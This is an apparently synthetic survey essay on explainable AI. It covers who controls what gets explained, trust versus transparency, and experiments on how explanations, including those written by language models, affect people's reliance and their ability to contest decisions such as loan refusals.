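# Motives for explaining AI systems and who controls what gets explained

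## Who explains AI systems, to whom, and for what reasons

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops ways to show people why a system produced a particular output or how the system works as a whole. MYCIN, a medical AI program of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its advice. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the later name to a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Explanations matter more now that banks, hospitals, employers and courts use AI systems in decisions about individual people. Engineers want explanations to help them repair a system, while the company that runs it may mainly want customers to accept it. People harmed by a decision want to know whether they can challenge it. An explanation that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another,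 so it matters who chooses the purpose.

### Why AI systems need explaining

A programmer who writes the rules of a program can look them up later. In machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, developers instead collect examples, such as past loans and a record of who repaid, and run a training procedure that adjusts a model until its outputs fit the examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, says that people specify how these models learn, but not what they learn. Methods for understanding the models have fallen behind what the models can do, which the survey calls the "interpretability gap". Smaller systems have a milder form of the same problem. Martens and colleagues give the example of random forests, a common method for tabular data that combines many decision trees and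 predicts well but is too complex for a person to follow.

Secrecy can make even a very simple system just as opaque. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by adding their income in thousands to 10 times the number of years they have spent in their job, and lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one year in the job scores 30 + 10 = 40, so the bank refuses the loan. Real credit models use far more inputs than this one, which anyone could calculate by hand. But the applicant sees only the refusal, and so knows as little about the system as if the bank had used a neural network.

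### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

The bank's formula is a self-interpretable model, a term used in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). A person can read the formula directly, and it is its own explanation. The report, written for NIST, the US standards institute, puts decision trees and regression models in the same class.

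When nobody can read a model directly, the usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. Many such methods need only the model's outputs for a set of chosen inputs, so they work on nearly any model. Another attraction, which Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, is that the owner can supply these explanations without disclosing the model. The drawback is that the explanation method is a second technical system, which can be wrong about the first. Some researchers accept this drawback because they expect readable models to be less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Phillips and colleagues discuss, argues that in many cases a readable model loses no accuracy. If that holds for credit scoring, a bank that buys an opaque model could have avoided the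 need for post-hoc explanations by choosing a readable one.

Two types of post-hoc explanation are common. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it pushed the output up or down. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Bordt and colleagues give an example of each as a customer might hear it: Mr Smith's low income was relevant to the refusal, or he would have received the loan with an income 10,000 euros higher. For the applicant who scored 40, an attribution would divide the result between income and years in the job, and the numbers would depend on the method's formula. A counterfactual would be that the bank would have lent at an income of 50.

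Explanations can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the whole system. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, use the example of a spam filter, whose user can ask why it caught a particular email or how it tells spam from other mail in general. At the bank, the local explanation is that the applicant scored 40 and needed 60, and the global explanation is the formula with its threshold. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know how the bank treats other people, which a true explanation of one refusal can leave out.

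### The parties

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking for whom. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, distinguishes three classes of people: developers who build the system, deployers who own it and put it to use, and its typical users. These classes suit an online shop better than a bank, because a loan applicant may never use the scoring system. In the loan scenario that Tomsett and colleagues describe, the staff who deal with customers operate the system, and more senior staff set the policy behind the decision. The applicant is the decision subject, the person about whom the system makes or informs a decision. Earlier borrowers also have a stake, because their records are in the training data.

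An examiner checks a system or its explanations from outside. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) gives the example of regulators who check a bank's risk model against privacy and anti-discrimination law. Courts, auditors and independent researchers can do similar work. Another group is the public, most of whom will never apply to this bank but have to live with the spread of such systems. Bordt and colleagues add two roles that concern the explanation itself. The explanation provider, usually the organisation that built or runs the system, issues the explanation. The recipient is either the decision subject or an examiner acting for them.

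These people differ widely in what they know. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, rate developers high on technical knowledge and low on knowledge of the field of use. They rate doctors and bankers who work with a system's outputs the opposite way, and patients and customers, who are subject to the decisions, low on both. In their scheme, patients and customers want to "understand, contest, or build trust in" decisions. Contesting and trusting may conflict, since a customer who has good grounds to contest a decision has no obvious reason to trust it. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, points out that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc account automatically meets the recipient's need.

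### Weller's eight goals, and who gains from them

Weller lists eight goals that people pursue under the name of transparency. The right-hand column applies each of them to the bank.

| Goal | Recipient | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand how the system works, to debug or improve it | Developer | An engineer checks whether years in the job really predict repayment |
| 2. Give a sense of what the system does and why, so that people can predict it in new situations and come to trust it | User | A loan officer learns that a long time in one job can make up for a low income |
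| 3. Help society become comfortable with the system's strengths and limits | Public | The bank publishes how often its scores turn out wrong |
| 4. Understand one decision, check it and challenge it | User, or here the decision subject | The applicant finds that the bank recorded one year in the job where the true figure was three |
| 5. Audit a decision in detail, especially after something has gone wrong | Expert, perhaps a regulator | A regulator traces a refusal through the stored data |
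| 6. Monitor the system and test it against safety standards | Testers | Staff compare scores with later repayments |
| 7. Make a user comfortable with a decision, so that they keep using the system | User | A reassuring letter keeps the refused applicant as a customer |
| 8. Lead a user into some action | User | The letter steers the applicant towards a costlier product |

The last two goals differ from the others in separating the audience of an explanation, meaning its recipient, from its beneficiary, the party whose interests it serves. For goals 7 and 8, Weller names the user as the audience and the deployer as the beneficiary. A shop that explains why it recommends a product, hoping for a click and a sale, is pursuing goal 8. The customer may well like the product, but the explanation serves the shop's purpose even if they don't.

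Weller considers the other six goals broadly good for society, provided the explanations are faithful. A faithful explanation matches how the system reached its output and leaves out nothing important. Weller compares this to the courtroom oath to tell the whole truth, but concedes that the standard is hard to define precisely and that good tests for it are still lacking.

An explanation may need very little content to serve goal 7. Weller describes a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a busy library copying machine. People let them in 60% of the time when they simply asked, 94% when they added that they were in a rush, and 93% when they added only that they had to make copies, which told nobody anything new. Letting a stranger make a few copies is a small favor, and people who have just been denied a loan may listen more critically. Still, Weller's worry that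 a deployer could use an empty explanation to soothe people is fair. The worry goes further for goal 8, because a deployer can choose, from many faithful explanations, the one that suits its own ends.

A bank pursuing goal 4 and a bank pursuing goal 7 can send the same letter. "Your income was too low for this loan" might be the start of an honest account or a way to end the conversation, and the applicant cannot see which the bank intends. Later lists of purposes mix the same kinds of goals. Martens and colleagues list five, starting with greater acceptance and adoption of the system, followed later by revealing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it. In *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI*, Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi (2024) sort the purposes into functional ones such as debugging, social or economic ones such as satisfying users, and normative ones such as making a loan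 refusal contestable. They value explainability only as a means, so they want anyone who calls for it to state what it should achieve.

### Transparency, trust and persuasion as separate aims

Researchers working on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, products or news, had to separate these motives early because a recommendation is often also an attempt to sell. Tintarev's lecture *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?*, which draws on earlier work with Judith Masthoff, lists seven purposes. An explanation can show how the system works (transparency), let users tell the system it is wrong (scrutability), raise their confidence in it (trust) or convince them to try or buy something (persuasiveness). It can also help them make good decisions (effectiveness), help them decide faster (efficiency) or make the system easier or more enjoyable to use (satisfaction).

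Weller groups all eight goals under transparency, including the sales pitch. For Tintarev, transparency is one of seven aims, and an explanation can achieve it and fail at the others. Two aims conflicted in one of Tintarev's experiments with Masthoff, where some participants saw film explanations tailored to their tastes, such as a warning that a film belonged to a genre they disliked. They were more satisfied with these than with impersonal explanations but made worse decisions, so a company that measured only satisfaction would have judged the personalised version a success.

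*Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate such explanations, distinguishes effectiveness, which serves users, from persuasiveness, which serves providers. An explanation that promotes sales may have to stress attractive features at the expense of an accurate picture of the model. More transparency also need not bring more trust, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) observes, because a clear view of a system may reveal behaviour that people dislike. Researchers in many studies nevertheless expect transparency to increase trust. In *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations* (2020), transparency is the most common stated purpose, and some of the studies treat trust as its indirect effect, an assumption that Renftle and colleagues dispute.

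Tintarev's list leaves out regulators and auditors because it concerns explanations for end users. It does include a term, "scrutability", for something that Weller's goal 4 only implies. A refused applicant gains little from a description of the scoring system without some way to act on it. Transparency, in the sense that matters here, means that people outside the bank get information they can use to check the system and to object to it.

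### When provider and recipient want different things

Whether a provider has a reason to give out that kind of information depends on the setting. Bordt and colleagues call a context cooperative when the parties share a goal. Engineers debugging their own model share a goal, and to a degree so do a company that builds skin cancer detection software and the doctors who use it. Everyone in such a context wants the most informative explanation available. In an adversarial context, the parties have opposed interests. The standard example is a bank that has refused a loan to a customer who wants to contest the refusal as discriminatory. The bank can foresee that the customer will use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to make the decision look incontestable, whatever the true reasons were.

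A bank can also have respectable reasons for withholding information. Tomsett and colleagues mention the lender's fear that applicants will game a system they understand too well, and Martens and colleagues note that a counterfactual naming an exact income reveals the bank's threshold. The bank and the applicant also share some interests. If a clerk typed one year in the job instead of three, the correct score is 60, and both sides gain from finding the mistake. Whether a context is cooperative or adversarial depends on the relationship between provider and recipient rather than on the software, so the same explanation method can serve in a cooperative context when an engineer tests the model and in an adversarial one when the bank sends the refusal letter.

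### Four decisions that make up control

Controlling an explanation means deciding whether to give one, which method to use, what to report, and who may check the result.

Phillips and colleagues accept that not every system needs an explanation, and a low-stakes tool may reasonably go without one. In practice, deployers have often provided explanations for their own staff. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations, and found that most explanations of single predictions went to the engineers who built the models. It tabulates eight uses, and in none of them did the explanations go to the person the decision was about. In the one that concerned loan repayment, they went to loan officers. This was partly because realistic counterfactuals were hard to compute and some explanations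 risked exposing private data. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews at nine news organisations. Seven of the nine personalised what readers saw, but even these rarely made explainability a priority, because daily operations came first. Both studies are small and relied partly on the researchers' own networks, and news feeds differ from loans. Still, they suggest that organisations commonly give no explanation to the people affected, and that this can happen without bad intent.

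The choice of method determines which questions an explanation can answer. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) matches types of explanation to users' questions. In its scheme, an attribution for a single case explains why the system produced a result, while counterfactual methods can also explain why it didn't produce another and what would have to change for a different result. An applicant who wants to know what to do next gets little help from an attribution, even an accurate one.

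Someone also has to choose what an explanation says, because an explanation method only produces evidence that must then be turned into a message. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) separates the evidence behind an explanation from its communication, and cites studies in which technically correct evidence led people to rely on a system wrongly because the explanation did not suit its reader. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that an income of 50 would have been enough, or that three years in the job would have been enough at the present income. Martens and colleagues describe a much worse case, in which a lender talks about income, job tenure and loan size but deliberately withholds that it would have approved the same applicant if she had been a man.

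Checking any of these statements requires access to the formula, or permission to run altered applications through the model and see the results. A refusal letter provides neither. The applicant could ask an examiner to investigate, but the examiner would need the same access. Unless a law or court order provides otherwise, the bank decides whether to grant it.

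## Explaining in order to win trust

Winning trust is one of the oldest reasons for explaining what an AI system does. A provider with this aim wants people to accept the system's output, so it has reason to judge an explanation by how they react. But people may react well because the explanation shows that the system is reliable or because it sounds convincing, and their reaction alone does not show which.

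### From medical advice to "trustworthy AI"

The builders of medical expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to a patient's data, needed doctors to act on the advice. In a survey by Teach and Shortliffe (1981), the feature physicians most wanted in such a system was the ability to explain its advice. Research on explanation continued for decades, but in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) complain that many later designers ignored it and built software around untested ideas, such as that an explanation should be simple, without ever checking whether the software helped anyone.

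DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (quoted in Atf and Lewis, 2025, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*). Appropriate trust means that a soldier, for example, relies on a system only where it works and overrides it when it fails.

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had set up, made explicability one of four ethical principles. Explicability roughly means openness about how a system works and what it is for. The guidelines gave two reasons for it: users' trust depends on it, and people cannot properly contest a decision without it. A bank could therefore cite the guidelines to support a letter that reassures customers or one that helps them complain.

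### How the aim shapes the explanation

Suppose a bank wants refused applicants to accept its decisions and remain customers. It cannot observe trust directly, so it measures proxies such as questionnaire answers, complaints, or the share of people who still have an account a year later. It then drafts several letters, sends each to a sample of applicants, and keeps the one with the best figures.

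In one draft, the bank says that it carefully considered the applicant's income and employment and found the income too low. In another, it prints the scoring formula and the recorded data, including one year in the job. An applicant who has been there for three years will spot the mistake and complain. Other readers may ask why a year in a job should count for as much as 10,000 of income. If the vaguer letter draws fewer complaints, the bank will keep it. This can happen without anyone at the bank lying or even intending to mislead.

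*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of 100 user studies by Zhang, An and colleagues, cites an earlier review which found that questionnaires about explanations mostly ask about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. Mueller and colleagues want designers to also test whether users understand the system better and whether users and the system make better decisions together. Those tests take more work than a satisfaction survey, because someone has to establish when the system is wrong.

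### The premises behind the claim

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, collected statements from the research literature about explanations and trust. Some authors wrote carefully of an appropriate level of trust, but many wrote simply that explanations increase it. Kästner and colleagues call this simple view the explainability-trust hypothesis. The reasoning behind it needs roughly four premises:

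1. People distrust a system because they do not understand it.
2. An explanation gives them that understanding.
3. What they come to understand speaks in the system's favour.
4. They therefore trust the system more and act on its output.

Lack of understanding is often not what limits people's trust. Some people start with very high trust in automated systems, as Kästner and colleagues point out, and an explanation cannot raise trust that is already at its maximum. Others base their trust on who made the system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a digital tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculation had little effect on the participants' trust, which they based largely on the belief that researchers had made the tool rather than a for-profit company.

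Explanations can also fail to improve people's understanding. Many explanation methods produce output that is too technical for laypeople, and readers who feel they have understood may be mistaken. Mueller and colleagues mention the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and warn that more explanatory material may strengthen the feeling of trust without improving understanding.

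Understanding an explanation may lower people's trust in the system. Engineers use explanations for debugging because they can reveal faults. The applicant who discovers a wrong entry in the bank's records has reason to trust the bank less. Kästner and colleagues review earlier experiments in which Kizilcec found that too much information eroded trust, and Papenmeier and colleagues found that explanations either reduced trust or made no difference.

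Kästner and colleagues conclude that some explanations will raise trust under some conditions, but that nobody should assume that explanations do so in general. However, a provider that tests its explanations learns which ones lower trust and can drop them. The explanations that customers see may then raise trust quite consistently.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated trust

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make the system deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Kästner and colleagues define a system as trustworthy to a person in some context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer detection system may therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who knows it in detail, but not yet to an oncologist who has no insight into it.

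People's trust in a system doesn't always match how trustworthy it is. A judge may put great trust in a racist system for assessing defendants, while an elderly driver may distrust a very reliable navigation system. Kästner and colleagues therefore distinguish between motives for creating trust. A developer or deployer may want people to use a product whether or not it deserves their trust. Society has an interest in people trusting technology only when it is reliable.

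They advise designers to put trustworthiness first, partly because designers have more control over it than over people's attitudes. A bad system in a courtroom also does harm whether or not the judge trusts it. An accurate explanation can still give a person grounds for believing that the system works, but those grounds are much weaker for an applicant who cannot tell an accurate letter from a merely plausible one.

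Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. If a credit model predicts well for employees but poorly for the self-employed, a loan officer with calibrated trust follows it for employees and reviews self-employed applicants closely. An explanation that makes the officer more confident in the model for both groups raises trust but worsens calibration. Mueller and colleagues count justified mistrust as a success for an explanation, because users then know which tasks not to hand over to the system.

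### Whether people can trust a system and still scrutinise it

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. They argue that explainability fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that a system is trustworthy, and if people then monitor the system less because of that belief. They describe two doctors who rarely check a medical AI. One has used it many times and discussed its errors with its engineers. The other has heard colleagues praise it or likes its interface. Both doctors trust the system under this definition, but only the first has a justification for doing so.

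Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can give a user this justification. An explanation of one diagnosis does not show how often the system is right, which tests on many cases measure. A doctor who uses explanations well is also monitoring the system, and so by definition does not fully trust it. They give the example of a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion and asks which parts of the image mattered most. The explanation highlights pixels far from the lesion, so the dermatologist overrules the AI.

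The patient may benefit from this, because the doctor and the AI are now more reliable together. Ferrario and Loi therefore argue that explanations can support the public's trust in the pair, even though they do not support the doctor's trust in the AI. The public can trust the pair partly because doctors don't fully trust the AI. A loan officer at a bank who examines explanations and overrules bad scores could serve applicants in the same way. But an applicant would need some reason to believe that the officer does this, and a letter explaining the score does not provide one.

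One objection is that patients might reasonably trust a system more if its developers had used explanations to find and repair errors. Ferrario and Loi reply that tests can establish the reliability of the finished system without explanations. But tests can do this only if they cover the cases that matter. If a test set contains almost no patients with dark skin, an explanation may reveal a fault that barely affects the overall accuracy figure.

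*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023) argues that explanations serve their moral purposes only if decision-makers examine them carefully, whereas trust is a disposition to put questions about reliability out of mind. An organisation that demands both asks its staff to hold incompatible attitudes. One remedy in the paper is to divide the work, so that some people deliberate and others trust. Another is to define trust as calibrated reliance, as many experimenters do, so that a loan officer can follow the model in routine cases and question it in odd ones. The conflict remains for a provider that wants people to stop asking about reliability.

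A different challenge to the usual order, in which explanation comes before trust, is that people may need trust because explanation fails. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, support this with a mathematical model. To explain something, the explainer must find a concept that the listener already has and build a bridge from it. The explainer knows *N* concepts, of which the listener shares *K*, but neither of them knows which. If the explainer tries one concept after another, the expected number of attempts is

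*N* / (*K* + 1).

If an explainer has 300 concepts and shares 9 of them with the listener, an explanation takes 30 attempts on average. If they share only 2, it takes 100. Every attempt takes time, and each failure can lower the expected gain from continuing. At some point it becomes rational to give up, even though common ground exists and both parties are honest. The listener then has to reject the advice or take it on trust. Truong and colleagues expect the problem to persist as AI systems become more expert, because an explainer who knows more needs longer when the amount of common ground stays the same.

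The search in the model is close to blind, whereas real listeners ask questions and steer the explainer towards what they know. The argument also doesn't excuse providers of simple systems from explaining them. A bank whose system adds two numbers can explain the rule in a sentence, so if it asks for trust instead, that isn't because the system is hard to explain. For systems that are hard to explain, Truong and colleagues recommend verifiable track records in particular fields, and compare this to how people trust calculators. Trust would then rest on tested performance rather than on the provider's claims.

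### The case for explaining to build trust

The trust motive has a good defence. Distrust can do harm, since a doctor who ignores a reliable cancer test will miss tumours. Explanations can reduce unwarranted distrust and also expose errors, as the dermatologist's case shows, so honest ones could raise trust where it is too low and lower it where it is too high. Defenders can add that a provider who deals with the same people repeatedly has a reason to be honest. Kästner and colleagues similarly argue that trust in a system that doesn't work is easily lost once the system fails, while a system that works well can gain trust through experience.

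How well this discipline works depends on what people find out afterwards. A driver learns within the hour whether the navigation system chose a good route, and can switch to a competitor the same day. A dermatologist may get a biopsy result to check the system's answer against. But a refused loan applicant never finds out whether they would have repaid, may apply only once, and rarely sees how the bank treated anyone else. Journalists or consumer groups can help by pooling such experiences if they can get enough cases.

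Repeated dealings also make some false explanations riskier than others. If a recommendation turns out badly, the customer may notice. But if a bank conceals that it uses an illegal criterion, its explanation will not arouse suspicion as long as it predicts repayment accurately. The defence is therefore fairly strong for everyday tools whose mistakes are easy to see, but weak for decisions like credit scoring.

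### The copier study and empty explanations

Experiments on empty reasons predate modern AI. In a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, an experimenter asked people at a copier for a favour. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and large if the experimenter had more. The figures Weller cites are for the small favour. In the table, the empty reason is having to make copies and the real one is being in a rush.

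| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

People often remember only the top row. When the favour was large, the empty reason did not help, but the real one still did. Each figure comes from only about 15 to 25 people, so the percentages are uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that people pay more attention to a reason when more is at stake, as it is for someone refused a loan.

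Eiband, Buschek and colleagues applied the idea to algorithms in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They had 30 people use a prototype that recommended meals and gave a real explanation, an empty one or none. People reported similar trust after empty and real explanations. But with about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

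A larger experiment on fact-checking includes a similar comparison, although it was designed to answer other questions. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave one group of participants an "explanation" that only restated the system's verdict and how certain it was. These participants rated it 4.7 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 5.0 and 5.1 in the two groups that got real explanations. They also reported using it in 34% of their decisions, compared with about 60% for real explanations. The certainty figure did give them some information. Still, the restatement differed from real explanations more clearly in reported use than in ratings, so ratings alone may be a poor basis for selecting explanations.

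### Earlier experiments on AI advice

Before 2025, most research in this area studied systems that sort or score cases, with explanations such as highlighted words or lists of important factors. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy reported that showing a system's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

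Mueller and colleagues describe work by Alam with a simulated diagnosis system, in which explanations affected trust and satisfaction only when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. An average over the whole session would hide that effect.

Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, mostly outside generative AI, in a meta-analysis. They found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which they call moderate, though it is small by the usual conventions in psychology. There seems to be some positive link, but differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared).

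The average is also limited as evidence for judging the trust motive, because two thirds of the studies used surveys and questionnaires, which measure how much people trust a system and not whether they should. A study in which explanations led people to trust a bad system would count in favour of the link between explanations and trust just as much as a study in which they led people to trust a good system.

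### When language models explain their answers

Language models changed the problem because they can write fluent reasons for almost any answer. These reasons usually support the answer but may not describe how the model reached it.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants looked for sources and became wary when the model contradicted itself. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Its responses varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and linked to sources.

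An explanation without sources raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong. Links to sources without an explanation cut agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. Yet participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and several wrote that the mere presence of links made a response more credible.

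Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A provider that removed the contradictions without correcting the answers would make its explanations more convincing but less useful for spotting errors.

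Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. High school graduates judged answers to hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it wrote while working towards the answer), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

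In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 208 people judged eight claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. They could use its verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. Two groups got plain-language explanations, one about the verdict and the other about why the system was uncertain. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict with one click, without leaving the page.

The table shows how often people accepted the AI's answer in the three experiments. The rates are comparable only within each experiment because the tasks differ too much between them.

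| Experiment | What people saw | Acceptance of correct answers | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
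| | Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Warren and colleagues | Verdict, certainty and evidence | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| | The same, with the verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| | The same, with the uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support a weaker claim. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, a small difference for groups of this size. Reasoning traces did not change acceptance of wrong answers and considerably increased acceptance of correct ones. The study's best evidence is for showing both sides, which reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about seven percentage points and still increased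 acceptance of correct ones.

The paper also reports false trust, its term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. For the one-sided argument this is 58.0 / (74.0 + 58.0), or 44%. It was highest, at 47%, when people saw no explanation. This measure depends on how often the system errs. If only one answer in twenty were wrong and people behaved the same way, false trust would fall to between 3% and 5% in every group. Better models thus make blind acceptance less harmful on average, but they don't make people better at noticing the errors that remain.

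In Warren and colleagues' study, the type of explanation made no statistically significant difference to how often participants followed the system, although the study may have been too small to detect a weak effect. Access to the evidence probably explains much of the contrast with Kim and colleagues' results. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. In a trial run, people focused so much on the evidence that they neglected the AI's explanations, and the researchers had to change the task and add a time limit.

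However, explanations reduced checking. Of the people who got only the verdict and its certainty, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups given a written explanation. People who trusted the system more also tended to use the evidence less, though the correlation was small and does not establish which came first. Even with the evidence available, some participants judged it by appearance. The researchers had left out the names of the sources, and these participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

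### Who gains influence when trust is the goal

When trust is the goal, the provider chooses how to measure success, runs the tests, sees the results and decides which explanation to issue. Recipients also have some influence, since their ratings and complaints affect that decision. But they can respond only to the versions they see, and without other evidence they cannot judge whether an explanation is accurate.

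In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted 66% of all answers when shown the one-sided argument, more than with any alternative. They also found it the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% of cases, compared with 72% for arguments on both sides and 57% for the reasoning trace). But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it did not record how the first model had worked. A provider that wanted acceptance or satisfaction would choose the one-sided argument, which also produced the highest acceptance of wrong answers.

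Explanations that win trust can also reduce the pressure to explain further. In the experiment with Theta, when people saw a correct answer without sources, they wanted to ask a follow-up question 71% of the time if the answer had no explanation and 28% of the time if it had one. For wrong answers, the figure fell from 65% to 28%. A company could record this as satisfied customers and lower support costs. Truong and colleagues worry that, in the longer term, a language model that wins trust with facile explanations will lead people to demand fewer explanations.

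Atf and Lewis borrow Dwyer's distinction between trust enforcement, which presents selected information in order to produce trust, and trust empowerment, which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide how much to trust. A provider that chooses empowerment has to accept that some people will examine its system and decide not to trust it.

A provider could still aim for trust but measure it differently, rewarding explanations that lead people to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. This would favour the two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' study. But someone has to know the right answers, as the experimenters did for their exam problems. A bank learns whether the borrowers it approved repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Even when a provider knows how often its system errs, outsiders have to take its word for it unless they can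 see the results or run their own tests.

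## Explaining so that others can check and object

A provider that aims for transparency has to judge its explanations by what outsiders can do with them. If a letter explaining a refusal leads applicants to make justified complaints, it has succeeded, even though it would do badly in a customer satisfaction survey. Success also depends on factors outside the letter, including the applicant's knowledge and an office that handles complaints.

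### From information to objection

If the bank sends the refused applicant its formula, its threshold of 60 and the data it used, the applicant can check whether the bank applied its own rule correctly. If the entry for years in the job is wrong, the applicant can have it corrected and get the loan. If it is right, they can wait until they have been in the job longer, or apply to a lender that ignores job tenure.

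Someone who objects that the rule itself is unfair needs more than the formula, which shows how much a year in a job counts but not why. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, warn that techniques that show how a model works may not help anyone judge whether the basis of its decisions is defensible. People usually make that judgment by intuition, which is little help with the odd statistical patterns that machine learning finds.

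In an example from *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023), a lender rejects a mortgage applicant for lack of a long loan history. The lender may use loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it tends to go with wealth. That explanation is true in both cases, but the applicant has a much better objection in the second.

### What fails when something is missing

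Outsiders can check and object only if the explanation is faithful, the recipient can use it, and an institution will act on an objection.

Suppose the bank's letter falsely says that an income of 40,000 would have been enough. The applicant gets a raise to 40,000, reapplies a few months later, scores 50 and is refused again. More generally, Vredenburgh (2022) points out in *The Right to Explanation* that people who act on false explanations change their behaviour without getting closer to their goals. The letter also draws attention away from the wrong entry.

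A faithful explanation doesn't have to be detailed. The Australian government used an algorithm to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year, so someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and nothing the rest of the year would seem to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and to have claimed too much while out of work. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without an explanation of their own case.

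Even accurate information is of little use to someone who cannot see its significance. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs in the US, and every employer turned him down. The applications all involved personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency that handles such cases. Vredenburgh doubts that many applicants in Behm's position would have complained without a lawyer in the family.

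Indiana had a similar problem when it automated its welfare applications. People received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate", but they no longer had a caseworker they could phone to find out which form or signature was missing.

An explanation also can't overturn a decision by itself. If the bank has no duty to answer complaints, the applicant may know what went wrong and still not get the loan. Vredenburgh adds that an appeals process is equally useless to people who can't tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

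### The moral case for a right to explanation

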